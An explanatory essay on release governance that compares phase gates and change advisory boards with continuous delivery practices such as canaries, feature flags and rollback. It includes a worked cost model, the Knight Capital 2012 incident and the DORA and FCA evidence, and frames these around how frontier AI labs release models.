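# Continuous Delivery and Phase Gates in the Release of Frontier AI Models

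## Two ways to decide that a change may go out

Continuous delivery and phase gates are two ways for an organisation to decide whether a new version of a product may go out to its users. A phase gate is a formal decision point that a project may not pass until a named authority has reviewed stated evidence and given approval. Continuous delivery is the practice of keeping software ready for release at all times, so that small changes can go out often and safely. Space agencies and many manufacturers use gates, while large web companies such as Google and Amazon have moved to continuous delivery. The frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them), developed within the software industry and share many of its habits. But some of the dangers they describe in their safety policies are ones that software companies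 have rarely had to plan for.

### Gates in product development, spaceflight and corporate IT

The best-known commercial version of the phase gate is Stage-Gate, a process for developing new products that the business scholar Robert Cooper named in print in 1988. Cooper's *The Stage-Gate Model* divides a project into five stages after an initial search for ideas: a quick study of the concept, a business case, development, testing and launch. Before each stage is a gate, run by senior managers called gatekeepers, who control the money and staff that the stage will need. The project team brings the types of documents and results agreed on in advance, and the gatekeepers judge them against criteria for readiness and business value. They can approve the project (Go), end it (Kill), pause it (Hold) or send it back for more work (Recycle). Cooper compares the process to five-card stud poker, where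 the bets grow as the players see more cards.

Gates of this sort mainly guard a company against a bad investment, and companies use them widely. Cooper and Edgett (2012), in *Best Practices in the Idea-to-Launch Process and Its Governance*, surveyed 211 businesses and found that nearly three-quarters had some formal process, though only 44.9% reported using theirs heavily. Among the best performers, 90% had a clearly defined process, compared with 44.4% of the worst. That comparison deserves some caution because the businesses graded their own performance and Cooper and Edgett ran the institute that owned the Stage-Gate trademark. Although they are leading advocates of the method, they advise companies to keep the full five stages for major projects and send low-risk modifications through a shorter version with three.

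Phase gates have older roots in spaceflight. In *Perspective third-generation new product processes*, Cooper (1994) traced the first generation of such systems to a process based on NASA's in the 1960s, and conceded that the later commercial versions had become slow and bureaucratic. NASA's systems engineering handbook splits a space flight project into seven phases, from concept studies through design, fabrication and launch to operations and closeout. The phases are separated by Key Decision Points, where a decision authority determines whether the project is ready to go on. An approval may carry conditions that the project must meet by an agreed date. A project that fails may correct its deficiencies and try again, or NASA may terminate it. Deciding early matters largely because, according to the handbook, significant design changes become more and more expensive from the preliminary design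 onward.

In corporate IT the usual gate is the change advisory board. The term comes from ITIL, a body of guidance on running IT services that a UK government department owned for many years. In ITIL, according to CERN's *Glossary*, a change is any addition, modification or removal that could affect a service, and the board advises a change manager on how to assess, prioritise and schedule changes. Some boards also approve changes, such as the one in the University of Houston's *IT Change Management Committee (CMC)* glossary, which meets weekly and approves those of medium to high priority, risk or impact. Sign-off by a manager or board outside the team that made the change is called external approval. Under ITIL, the amount of approval needed varies with the change. A password reset may need none, while a major software release may need approval at many steps.

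A board of this kind has a harder job in one respect than NASA's decision authorities, who review a spacecraft at a handful of decision points over several years before it flies. A web service has no final phase, and its developers produce changes every day. A committee that has to consider each change must either meet constantly or let the changes pile up.

### Why software teams turned away from gates

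Software teams mostly let changes pile up before releasing them. *Continuous Delivery* (Humble and Farley, 2010), the book that gave the newer method its name, describes an industry in which months commonly passed between deciding to make a change and delivering it to users, and release cycles sometimes lasted more than a year. Releases were done manually. In one scenario from the preface, the last release took a weekend of working until three in the morning, and the person who carried it out quit soon afterwards. A sample product in the book takes about three and a half months to go from idea to release, and spends roughly one of those months waiting between steps.

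Besides causing delay, large releases made failures hard to diagnose. When a hundred changes go out together and the service breaks, the cause may be any one of them or an interaction between two. A hundred changes make 4,950 possible pairs, while ten make 45. The developer who wrote the faulty line may have finished it three months ago and forgotten how it works.

Large releases also tend to lead to larger ones. Google's book on software engineering gives the example of YouTube, where every release went through a 50-hour cycle of manual testing by a remote team. When a release takes that much work, its managers are tempted to delay it for a little more testing. Meanwhile, someone asks to add another feature that is almost ready, and the release grows again. The research programme DORA argues that external approval can have the same effect, because slow sign-off leads teams to bundle more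 work into fewer releases.

By 2009 a few companies were describing the opposite approach in public. Timothy Fitz, an engineer at the online chat company IMVU, described its system in an essay that Startup Lessons Learned's *Continuous deployment and continuous learning* (2009) quotes at length. Whenever a developer submitted code, 30 to 40 machines ran all the automated tests in nine minutes. If the tests passed, the new code went to the website in another six minutes. IMVU did this fifty times a day on average. Fitz granted that shipping less often might reduce downtime, but argued that mistakes would keep slipping through and that each one would be harder to repair. He argued that more automated testing would not solve the problem either, because no test suite can match the random and malicious behavior of all its users. On this view, the live service is the last and most demanding test,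 so a team should release code to it quickly, with as little new code as possible each time.

The same year, *10 deploys per day* (Allspaw and Hammond, 2009) described similar practice at the photo-sharing site Flickr. The talk was as much about a conflict between departments as about a technique. Developers wanted to change the site, but operations staff, who had to keep it running, refused because it kept breaking without warning. According to the summary of the talk in dev2ops' *10+ Deploys Per Day* (2009), a business needs change, so staff should lower the risk by making changes smaller and more frequent.

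Humble and Farley turned such habits into an engineering method centred on the deployment pipeline, an automated route from developer to user. When a developer submits a change, a server compiles the program, runs quick tests on its parts and stores the result. The same copy then goes through longer automated tests of whether the program does what its users need, which typically finish within an hour or two. Further tests, some of them by people, follow in settings increasingly similar to the live service, and operations staff can then put the version live by pressing a button. A version that fails at one stage does not normally reach the next. The stages are therefore gates in a loose sense, but most of the decisions are automated, and each concerns one small change.

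Humble and Farley also write that "releases are essentially without risk" when a team can return to an earlier version as easily as it can move to a new one. In their view, the worst outcome is a critical bug, which the team removes by going back to a version without it. This argument assumes that the team will notice the bug and that returning to the old version will end the harm, which are both reasonable assumptions for a web page that fails to load.

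The practice spread quickly but unevenly. Humble's *Continuous Delivery Sounds Great, but Will It Work Here?* reports that in 2011 Amazon changed its live systems every 11.6 seconds on average, counting all its services together. Google's search engine went from a target of one release a week, which its engineers often missed, to one release every other day. *The Top 10 Adages in Continuous Deployment*, by Parnin, Helms and colleagues (2017), describes a 2015 meeting of ten companies whose deployment rates ranged from a thousand a day to one or two a year.

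Parnin and colleagues also explain why the economics had shifted. In 1981 the engineer Barry Boehm had shown that the cost of a fix rises tenfold with each phase of development, so a $100 repair during coding becomes a $10,000 repair once the product is in use. That was a good argument for heavy checking before release. But if a user reports the fault a day after the developer wrote the code, the repair still costs about $100. A fault found late costs as much to fix as before, though Parnin and colleagues note that it is probably in a feature few people use.

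They add that products with high safety or regulatory requirements might not be able to adopt the method in full. Humble is more confident, and dismisses much conventional risk control as "theater", meaning checklists and meetings that prove someone followed a process. But Humble accepts that traditional risk management can work when people do it well. One of Humble's examples suggests a mixed arrangement. Etsy, an online marketplace, deployed continuously but separated the systems that handled payment card data. A dedicated team ran those systems, and a second person had to approve each change.

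### Deployment, release and two similar names

Deployment means installing a version of the software in a place where it runs. Release means making it, or some function in it, available to users. As Humble (2010) writes in *Continuous Delivery vs Continuous Deployment*, "deployment does not imply release". A team can deploy to a test environment without any customer noticing. It can also deploy to the live service and keep the new function hidden, as Instagram did with some features for up to six months while it stabilised the code. Teams usually do this with a feature flag, a switch in running software that turns a function on or off for chosen users without new code. Writers on AI often say "deployment" where a software engineer would say "release". The distinction matters for models because a lab can put a new model to work among its own staff, a practice known as internal deployment,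 long before any customer has access to it.

Continuous deployment sends every change that passes the automated tests to users automatically, whereas continuous delivery keeps every such change ready for release and lets someone choose when it goes out. Fowler (2013), in *Continuous Delivery*, suggests testing for this by asking whether a business sponsor could request that the current development version go live at a moment's notice without anyone panicking. Humble insists that the reasons for holding back a release should be business reasons, such as a software change that depends on a hardware change, but the definition doesn't rule out other reasons. Continuous delivery, unlike continuous deployment, is therefore compatible with a gate, since a company can keep its software permanently ready and still require formal approval before release.

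### What an AI lab changes when it releases something

Humble's current definition, in *What is Continuous Delivery?*, covers "changes of all types", including new features, configuration changes, bug fixes and experiments. An AI lab also makes several types of change, and they are less alike than the word "release" suggests.

The largest change is a new set of weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Most leading labs keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access, but other developers publish theirs for anyone to download. A lab can also train an existing model further, adjusting its weights to change the model's manner, correct a fault or add a skill. Customers may keep using the product under the same name and notice only that it behaves differently.

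Other changes to a release don't change the model's weights. An employee can, in minutes, rewrite the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words. A lab can also tighten or loosen its safety filters, which are separate programs, often smaller models, that check requests and answers and block some of them. When a model works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps, it acts through tools such as a web browser, a company's files or the ability to run code. Each new tool widens what the model can do.

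The software method suits some of these changes better than others. An edit to a system prompt is small, and an engineer can read exactly what is new in it. A lab can release new weights to a few users first, but it cannot split them into a hundred separate changes to find the one that did the damage, and no reviewer can read the difference between two sets of weights as they would a few altered lines of code. A short edit can also have a large effect. For example, a single line may give an agent permission to send email. Many of the companies at the 2015 meeting tested configuration changes less rigorously than code, and their developers could cause an outage with one invalid setting.

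A lab has to choose between the two methods separately for weights, further training, prompts, filters and tools. For each, it decides whether it can release changes in small steps and withdraw them if something goes wrong, or whether they should wait until someone with the power to block them has examined the evidence.

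## How canary releases, feature flags and rollback work

Suppose an online shop receives 1,000 requests a second, and one of its developers has rewritten the code that calculates delivery charges. Under continuous delivery, the change goes through a fixed series of steps before it reaches every customer, and software makes most of the decisions. The early steps expose no customers to the change, but they mostly catch faults that someone thought to test for. The later steps catch more because real customers are using the new code, but the faults affect some of those customers.

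### Review, automated tests and the shadow test

At Amazon, a teammate must first approve each change before it joins the main copy of the code, and the pipeline blocks any change without this approval. This is normally the last time a person reviews the change before it reaches customers, as the engineer Clare Liguori explains in an article that Amazon's cloud computing business attached to its comments to the US standards agency NIST (AWS, 2021). Reviewers therefore consider more than whether the code is correct. The article's sample checklist includes whether existing monitoring will cover the change and whether the team could roll it back without trouble.

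The change then goes through the automated tests in the deployment pipeline, and a failure in any of them stops it. Amazon's pipelines first test the program's parts with simulated versions of the services they depend on. The last test environment, which Amazon calls gamma, has the same alarms as the live service. Automated tests there use the service as a customer would and send it invalid requests to check that it rejects them properly. Some teams also test it with many random inputs or run a short test under heavy load.

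The developer has also put the new calculation behind a feature flag, as Google recommends for all changes. The old calculation is still in the program, and customers get the old delivery charges until someone turns the flag on.

A shadow test can now try the new calculation on real traffic. The shop sends copies of incoming requests to the new version, but customers still receive their answers from the old one. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of guidance for engineers who run live services, calls this technique "traffic teeing". The developer can list every basket for which the two versions produce different charges. If the rewrite was supposed to leave the charges unchanged, any difference is a reason to stop. If the shop meant to change them, the developer has to work out which differences are intended.

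However, the copied requests can interfere with the live service. If both versions share a cache, a temporary store of recent answers, the new version may reuse answers that the live version has just stored there, and so look faster than it is. The shop must also make sure that a copied request does not charge a customer's card a second time. Because customers never see the shadow answers, the test cannot measure how they would react to them.

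### The canary and its control group

In a canary release, the new version first serves a small share of real traffic. *Introducing Kayenta*, by Kaul and Phillips, gives 1% as an example. It recommends comparing the canary with a second small group of newly started servers that run the old version, instead of with the rest of the service. A server that has just started often behaves differently from one that has been running for weeks, so in a comparison with the older servers, the effects of a restart could be mistaken for effects of the new code.

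Google advises comparing the new version with a control group that runs the old version at the same time, rather than comparing the service before and after a full replacement. If the shop replaced the old version on a Monday, a before-and-after comparison would set a working day against a weekend. A simultaneous control group draws on the same customers at the same hour and faces the same problems elsewhere in the system. Google has also found that updating a mobile app can change how people use it even when the product stays the same. For some of its larger apps, it therefore sends the control group a placebo, the old version packaged as an update.

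A team also has to record errors separately for each version. In one of Google's examples, a canary receives 5% of traffic and fails 20% of its requests. This raises the error rate of the whole service by only one percentage point, which an engineer watching only the total could mistake for normal variation.

To judge a canary, Google prefers signals that closely track trouble for users, such as failed requests and slow responses, and suggests using no more than about a dozen. Higher processor use is a poor signal because it may not affect anyone. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018), which describes Google's internal system for judging canaries, reports that good measures of health are "surprisingly rare". For the shop, error rates and response times would reveal a calculation that crashes or hangs. But if the new code promptly returned a delivery charge ten times too high,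 both measures would look normal. The shop would notice only if it also tracked the average charge or the number of completed orders.

### How software judges a canary

Kayenta, an open-source tool that Google and Netflix developed from Netflix's internal system, turns the comparison into a score. Spinnaker is the delivery software that runs Kayenta, and its guide *How canary judgment works* describes the method. Kayenta first checks that data exist for both groups. Missing data do not automatically fail the canary, because an error counter may be empty when there have been no errors. After cleaning the data, Kayenta tests each measure for a significant difference between the groups. One of its tests, the Mann-Whitney U test, ranks the values from both groups together and checks whether one group's values tend to rank higher than chance would explain.

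The score is the percentage of measures that pass, so nine out of ten gives 90. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary* suggests starting with a pass mark of 95 and a marginal band that begins at 75. A canary above the pass mark goes on to the next stage, and one below 75 triggers a rollback. The software can refer a marginal score to a person. With these settings and ten equally weighted measures, a single failure is enough to require that review. This may happen often, because a harmless release would fail at least one measure 40% of the time if the measures were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm.

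Google's system is stricter in form because it returns only PASS or FAIL, and one failed check normally fails the whole canary. To avoid constant false alarms, it learns from earlier releases which checks each service usually fails and ignores those failures. A separate rollout tool receives the verdict and then continues the release, rolls it back or alerts a person. The system needs at least five minutes of data, and in 2018 it was evaluating hundreds of thousands of changes a day.

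Davidovič and Beyer acknowledge that a system that learns from past releases can come to treat dangerous behaviour as normal if engineers keep retrying a bad release. Engineers have also ignored a correct FAIL verdict and released a broken version because they did not trust the system.

The evidence that automated canaries prevent outages is encouraging but weak. According to Davidovič and Beyer, Google's system has probably prevented hundreds of outages serious enough to need a written investigation, and groups at Google that do not use it have noticeably more of them. Those groups may differ in other ways, though, and Davidovič and Beyer say the team struggled to measure the system's effect. In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley report an estimate by the navigation app Waze that canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents. Both figures are the companies' own estimates, and Waze's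 implies that canaries would not prevent most of its incidents.

Some companies now see canaries as protection against AI-written code. Dauginis and Chen, in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, report that over 80% of service releases at their company, CloudKitchens, go through a canary. They had not yet seen code quality fall, and they credit careful human inspection for this. But they expect companies to need lighter safeguards as the volume of code grows.

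### How many requests a canary needs

Suppose that 0.5% of the shop's requests normally fail and that the new code raises this to 0.6%. The shop wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise, and accepts a 5% chance of raising an alarm when there is no difference. For two groups of equal size, the usual approximation for the number of requests needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

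Here p₁ is the old failure rate, 0.005, and p₂ is the new one, 0.006. The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate in a test for a difference in either direction, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection. The first bracket squared is about 7.85, the second bracket is 0.010939, and the squared difference between the rates is 0.000001. The result is about 86,000 requests in each group.

At 1,000 requests a second, a 1% canary receives ten a second and takes about two hours and 23 minutes to reach 86,000. About 516 of those requests fail, of which 430 would also have failed under the old version. The new code has therefore caused 86 extra failures, affecting at most 86 customers. A shop with a hundredth of the traffic would have to run the same canary for ten days. In practice the numbers are somewhat higher, because the formula treats requests as independent, but one customer may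 send several that fail for the same reason.

A larger canary would reveal the fault sooner, but after the same number of extra failures. If the shop split its traffic evenly between the versions, each group would reach 86,000 requests in under three minutes, again with 86 extra failures. A small canary helps because people and machines take time to react. If the shop needs another half hour to notice the result and withdraw the change, the 1% canary adds 18 failures in that time, whereas a version serving everyone adds 1,800. A small canary also limits the damage from faults much worse than expected.

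Severe faults show up much sooner. A fivefold rise in the failure rate, from 0.5% to 2.5%, takes roughly 580 requests to detect, or about a minute of the shop's canary. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* concludes that a canary should look for acute problems over a few hours or a day, while later, larger stages can pick up smaller differences. Some failures are too rare for the canary or the later stages to detect.

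The formula applies only if the shop checks the result once, after collecting all 86,000 requests. Engineers rarely wait that long. Each extra check increases the risk of a false alarm, and checking a 5% test at ten evenly spaced points raises the overall false-alarm rate to about 19%. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) found that developers at Netflix were checking Kayenta's results repeatedly because they wanted to catch faults early.

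They replaced the single test with a sequential one, which keeps the false-alarm rate below its limit however often anyone looks. The test draws a band of uncertainty around each group's results and raises an alarm when the bands no longer overlap. The bands have to be wider to allow for repeated looks. After 10,000 observations in a group, Lindon and colleagues' formulas give a band of about 2.8 percentage points either side of the estimate, compared with 1.4 for a single look. The sequential test therefore needs roughly four times as much data for the same precision, but it can stop as soon as a large fault appears.

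In one of the two case studies, a bug stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device, and the test detected it in 11 seconds. In the other, videos took longer to start, and the test detected the delay in 65 seconds. Netflix's earlier method would have taken 30 minutes or more. The second case shows why the test compares whole distributions instead of averages. A new version can leave the average delay unchanged while making a few users wait far longer, and those users may already have had the slowest connections.

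### From one percent to everyone

After the canary passes, the shop raises the new version's share in steps, perhaps to 10%, then 50%, then 100%. It checks the same measures at each step, and the larger groups make smaller differences visible. Amazon's pipelines start with a single machine or a small percentage of requests. The first wave then covers one region, chosen for its low traffic, and later waves cover several regions at once. Graphite's *How Amazon deploys code* quotes minimum waiting times from Liguori's article of one hour after the single machine, 12 hours after the first regional wave and two to four hours after each later wave. The pipeline can also wait for a minimum amount of use, such as 100 requests to a particular function, because time without use is no evidence that the new code works.

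The shop's error budget determines how much failure it will tolerate during a rollout. Suppose it has promised that 99% of requests will succeed over a month. The budget is the remaining 1%, and since 0.5% of requests fail anyway, half of it is left for accidents. A release that failed 20% of requests everywhere would use up that half in about 18 hours, while a canary with 0.5% of the traffic could fail every request all month without breaking the promise. Many teams hold back new features once they have used up the budget, so it works as a kind of gate that relies on a numerical limit instead of a committee's decision. Google points out that this calculation covers only availability and leaves out incidents such as a data leak.

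Blue-green deployment is another way to switch versions. The shop keeps two complete copies of its system. One serves customers while engineers install and test the new version on the other, and then a router sends the traffic to the new version. To roll back, the router sends the traffic to the old copy again. This requires running two full systems at once, and if all the traffic moves at once, the shop can only compare results from before and after the switch. Google notes that a team can avoid this by moving the traffic gradually, so that one copy acts as the canary and the other as the control.

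The flag lets the shop undo the change faster. If customers start to complain about delivery charges, an engineer can turn the new calculation off without installing anything, and the servers return to the old one. A flag kept for such emergencies is often called a kill switch. Turning a flag on still changes a live service, so Amazon sends flag settings through a separate pipeline with the same gradual steps and automatic rollback as code, and Google warns against turning a flag on for all users at once.

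The last step is to delete the old calculation and the flag. This changes nothing visible, and teams often put it off. Parnin and colleagues found that the practice varied widely among the ten companies they studied and that leftover flags often added to technical debt, the accumulated clutter in code that makes later changes harder. As long as both calculations remain in the program, a wrong setting can switch the old one back on.

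### Rollback and stored data

To roll back an ordinary installation, the pipeline reinstalls the previous version, which it has kept. AWS's *Use staggered deployment and release strategies* describes replacing at most 33% of the servers at a time, so that the rest can carry the traffic, and the same procedure works for reinstalling the old version. Rolling back this way takes longer than changing a flag or a router setting. It also requires servers that still respond, and the computers that crashed after a faulty CrowdStrike update in 2024 did not.

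Rolling back a program does not roll back the data the new version has written. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* gives the example of a new version that compresses data before saving it. Once it has saved anything, the old version cannot safely return, because it cannot read compressed data. Similar incompatibilities can arise between servers running different versions during a rollout, even when the developer has changed only one number in the code. For example, if servers signal each other every five seconds to show that they are running, and the new version changes the interval to ten, servers on the old version will receive no signal from the updated ones for more than five seconds, treat them as failed and close the connection.

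Amazon splits such a change into two phases. In AWS's example, a team wants to change the format in which a service stores its data from XML to JSON. In the first phase, Prepare, the team updates every server to read both formats but continue writing XML. The team can roll back this phase because no JSON exists yet. In the second phase, Activate, the servers begin writing JSON. The team can roll back this phase too, because the version from the first phase reads both formats.

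The team cannot undo both phases, because the original version cannot read JSON. Amazon therefore waits between the phases, usually for a few days, to be confident that it will not need the original version again. It also checks that every server has completed the first phase, because a server that missed it would fail when it tried to read JSON. The service must keep reading XML until all the old data is in JSON.

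Teams change databases in much the same way. If the shop wants to store delivery charges in a new column, it adds the column and has the program write to both the old and the new one. It then copies the old records across and switches the program to reading from the new column. It deletes the old column only after the new one has worked for some time, so that it can reverse every step before the deletion.

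AWS also recommends rehearsing the rollback. In a test environment with several servers, the team installs the new version on half of them, then on all, and then reverses the steps while simulated customers use the service. Some changes at Amazon passed all their tests but caused errors in production because the test environment had only one server, or updated all its servers at once, and so never ran the old and new versions side by side.

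### Knight Capital, 2012

On August 1, 2012, the US brokerage Knight Capital lost control of an automated trading system for about 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, traces the accident to 2003, when Knight stopped using a trading function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg split a large order into smaller ones and relied on a counter to stop when it had bought or sold enough. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

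In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was about to open a new trading programme, and Knight wrote code to take part. The new code reused the flag that had once turned on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, so that the flag would activate only the new function. Starting on July 27, Knight installed the new code on its servers over several days, but a technician missed one of the eight. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

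Only the installation was gradual. The exchange's programme opened on August 1, so the new code had no live orders of that kind to process before then. When those orders came, they reached all eight servers. Seven handled them correctly, but on the eighth the flag activated Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending orders long after it had filled the originals. Knight's system made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

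Starting at about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, senior staff could see unusual positions building up in an account with a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. It also had no procedure for deciding when engineers should disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

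The engineers looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they rolled back the new code on the seven servers that were working correctly. This made things worse because those servers still held Power Peg and the incoming orders still carried the flag, so all seven began to malfunction in the same way as the eighth.

Knight had skipped the last step, removing old code and retiring its flag. Without Power Peg on the servers, the missed installation would probably have been a minor fault. The SEC concluded that a second check of the installation could also have prevented the accident. Running a canary on a few live orders, and comparing the orders leaving the system with those entering it, would have revealed the fault while it was small, provided the canary included the eighth server. Knight would still have needed a kill switch that stopped the trading itself,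 because going back to the earlier software was dangerous.

By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short about $3.15 billion more. It lost over $460 million on these positions. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty the following year.

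## The case for light approval and the evidence behind it

Knight Capital's accident does not count against continuous delivery, because Knight ran no canary, ignored its warnings and could not safely return to its old software. Advocates of the method claim only that a team which does these things well can release changes without external approval. They rarely set out the argument as a list of premises, but it needs five:

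1. Changes are small, and a team can separate each one from the others.
2. Failures show up quickly in something the team measures.
3. Rollback is fast and returns the service to its earlier state.
4. The share of users who receive a change limits the harm it can do.
5. Nothing serious happens before release.

Most websites meet these conditions fairly well, though powerful AI models put all five under strain.

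### What a faulty change costs

A simple formula shows what each premise contributes. For a change that turns out to be faulty:

expected loss = s × h × t + R

Here s is the share of users exposed to the change, h is the harm per minute if all users were exposed, and t is the number of minutes the team takes to detect and reverse the fault. R is any further harm that reversal does not undo, such as damage to stored data.

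Suppose the online shop's new delivery calculation has a bug that makes half of all orders fail, which would cost $300 a minute if every customer had the new version. A canary release gives it to only 1% of customers. The monitoring takes ten minutes to raise an alarm and an engineer takes five more to turn off the flag, so the failed orders cost 0.01 × $300 × 15, or $45. Refunding a customer who tried again and paid twice takes $20 of staff time, which brings the total to $65. If the shop had released the change to everyone and needed four hours to notice the fault and reinstall the old version, the failed orders alone would have cost $72,000.

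Suppose the shop has a change advisory board of six people, each costing $60 an hour, who spend five minutes on every change. The board then costs $30 per change. If one change in 20 is faulty and the board catches a tenth of the faulty ones, it stops one fault per 200 changes, at a cost of $6,000. That is well worth paying to avoid a $72,000 loss, but far too much to avoid a $65 one.

The $6,000 doesn't include the cost of delay and paperwork, which can be large. In Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, a manager at Morgan Stanley describes an engineer who needed 81 steps to get the paperwork created and approved for a single line of code.

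With these numbers, the shop should do without the board if a faulty change costs less than $6,000, and each premise helps keep the cost below that. Small changes shorten t, because engineers can withdraw one without losing the others. If the shop had released the new calculation in a package with 99 other changes, one of which closed a security hole, rolling back the package would reopen the hole. The engineers would have to find the bug while orders kept failing, and with every customer exposed, the loss would reach $6,000 in 20 minutes.

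A fault that no measure detects does more harm than one detected late. With no alarm, the team assumes the new version has passed and releases it to everyone, so s rises to 1 while t keeps growing. An undercharge that cost the shop only $10 a minute would add up to $432,000 in 30 days.

Rollback affects both t and R. If the new code had shown one customer's home address to another, turning off the flag would prevent further disclosures but could not undo the first. A smaller canary would make such a disclosure less likely, but not less serious if it happened.

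Limiting a release to a small share of users helps only if the harm stays with those users. A canary server that writes to the same database as all the others can corrupt every customer's records, which makes the effective value of s 100% even if the server handles only 1% of users.

The formula also covers only harm after release. Developers can usually ignore earlier harm, because a bug on a test machine with invented customers hurts nobody. If the test machine could charge real bank cards, the formula would omit those losses, and neither a canary nor a rollback would reduce them. A board that met just before release would also be too late, so the shop would need a gate before testing.

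### The DORA surveys

The example assumes that the board catches a tenth of the faulty changes. The best-known evidence that real boards do worse comes from DORA's surveys. *Accelerate* (2018), by Forsgren, Humble and Kim, describes and analyses the first four years of these surveys, which collected over 23,000 responses from people at more than 2,000 organisations between 2014 and 2017. The researchers sent invitations through mailing lists and social media, aiming especially at people familiar with DevOps, the movement to bring software developers and operations staff together. They also encouraged those people to invite friends and colleagues, a method called snowball sampling. It reaches many people cheaply but doesn't ensure that they represent the industry.

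The surveys used four measures of how well a team delivers software. Forsgren and colleagues then applied cluster analysis, which groups similar answers without any prior labels for which answers are good, and found groups of high, medium and low performers in each year.

| Measure | What respondents estimated | High performers compared with low, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | Time from submitting code to running it in the live service | 440 times faster |
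| Deployment frequency | How often they deploy code to the live service | 46 times more often |
| Time to restore service | Time to recover from an outage or similar incident | 170 times faster |
| Change fail rate | Share of changes that degrade the service or need a repair | One-fifth as high |

Forsgren and colleagues found that the teams that released most often also had the fewest failures and recovered fastest. They conclude that there is no trade-off between speed and stability, although managers have traditionally slowed changes down to make them safer.

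External approval did badly in the same data. *The 2014 State of DevOps Report is here* (2014), a post on Humble's Continuous Delivery website, reported that it significantly affected throughput "while doing almost nothing to improve stability". According to a passage from the book quoted by Team Topologies, teams with external approval had longer lead times, deployed less often and took longer to restore service, and their approval process had no correlation with the change fail rate. Forsgren and colleagues call such approval "worse than having no change approval process at all".

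The book is less consistent elsewhere. Its first chapter lists change boards among the factors that did not predict performance, while its second links them to lower speed and stability. The stability claim seems to rest on the time to restore service, since the fail rate showed no correlation with boards. Slower recovery would make sense if urgent repairs have to wait for the same approval as any other change. In the formula, such a board increases t without changing the number of faults.

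DORA's *State of DevOps 2019* (2019), a smaller survey of almost 1,000 people, found that organisations with formal external approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. According to a passage quoted by Redgate, a database software maker, DORA again found no evidence that formal approval lowers the fail rate. It did find support for its argument that slow approval leads teams to release changes in larger batches. Teams also did better when they clearly understood their approval process, so a company can gain something by making the process clearer, even if it keeps its approval board.

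DORA recommends the combination that Amazon uses, review by a teammate followed by automated tests. It also advises teams to identify high-risk changes early and scrutinise them more closely. The board would still coordinate teams and weigh large business risks. Forrester's *The New Change Management* points out that the research compares centralised with decentralised approval and does not show that companies can manage without a change process.

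### The Financial Conduct Authority's review

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks, insurers and other financial firms, studied technology changes to reduce the harm that failed ones do to consumers. *Implementing Technology Change* (2021) draws on data about more than a million changes that firms made in 2019, along with questionnaires and workshops. Much of this evidence comes from firms' own records, so it is a useful check on opinion surveys.

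Advocates of light approval most often quote the finding on change advisory boards, which many of the firms used to check major changes. The boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms the board rejected no changes all year. The FCA questioned whether boards worked as assurance. Most firms had said they were confident that they could assess risks and approve major changes, but Osborne Clarke's *FCA publishes analysis risks impact new technology* notes that the review's wider findings did not support this confidence.

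A high approval rate is weaker evidence against a change board than it looks. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, 1.6% of all changes and 3.8% of major ones caused an incident. If 3.8% of the changes coming before a board would fail, a board with perfect foresight would approve more than 96% of them. The 3.8% counts only changes that went ahead, so it leaves out any bad ones that boards stopped. A team may also repair or withdraw a weak proposal before the meeting because it expects hard questions. Judging a board requires knowing whether the changes it rejected were worse than those it approved, which an approval rate cannot show. A board that rejects nothing for a year is harder to defend, unless its real job is to keep changes from conflicting with each other. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* reports a similar suggestion from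 the FCA, that boards may act more as "flight control" than as a check.

The review's other findings give some support to both methods. Firms with frequent releases, modern system designs and automated infrastructure had more successful changes. HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) reports that workshop participants blamed the high failure rate of major changes on their complexity and the difficulty of splitting them into smaller parts. This fits the premise that changes should be small. Emergency changes, which firms usually approve faster, failed slightly less often than average, at 1.5%. The FCA thought staff might take more care with them.

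But the FCA also says that firms with strong governance and risk management made more successful changes. The legal blog Regulation Tomorrow reports that firms whose governance arrangements had been in place longer tended to have higher success rates. These findings need not contradict DORA, since governance covers much more than a weekly board meeting, but they make the review hard to cite as a general case against formal control.

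### How much weight the evidence can bear

Both bodies of evidence are correlational, and DORA's also relies on people's reports about their own teams. Forsgren and colleagues state that they did no causal analysis because they lacked the data for it, and that such analysis generally requires randomised studies. The book's diagrams nevertheless suggest causation, since readers may take an arrow between two boxes to mean "drives" or "affects" as well as "predicts".

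In DORA's data, the same person usually describes the approval process and estimates the results, so someone who resents the approval board may rate everything around it as slow. Toby Weston, an engineer at Deutsche Bank who helped run a DORA survey there, warns in the Team Topologies article that experienced teams may judge themselves more harshly than beginners do. People can also badly misjudge their own speed. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) cites a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which AI tools slowed developers by 19%, though they believed the tools had made them 20% more efficient.

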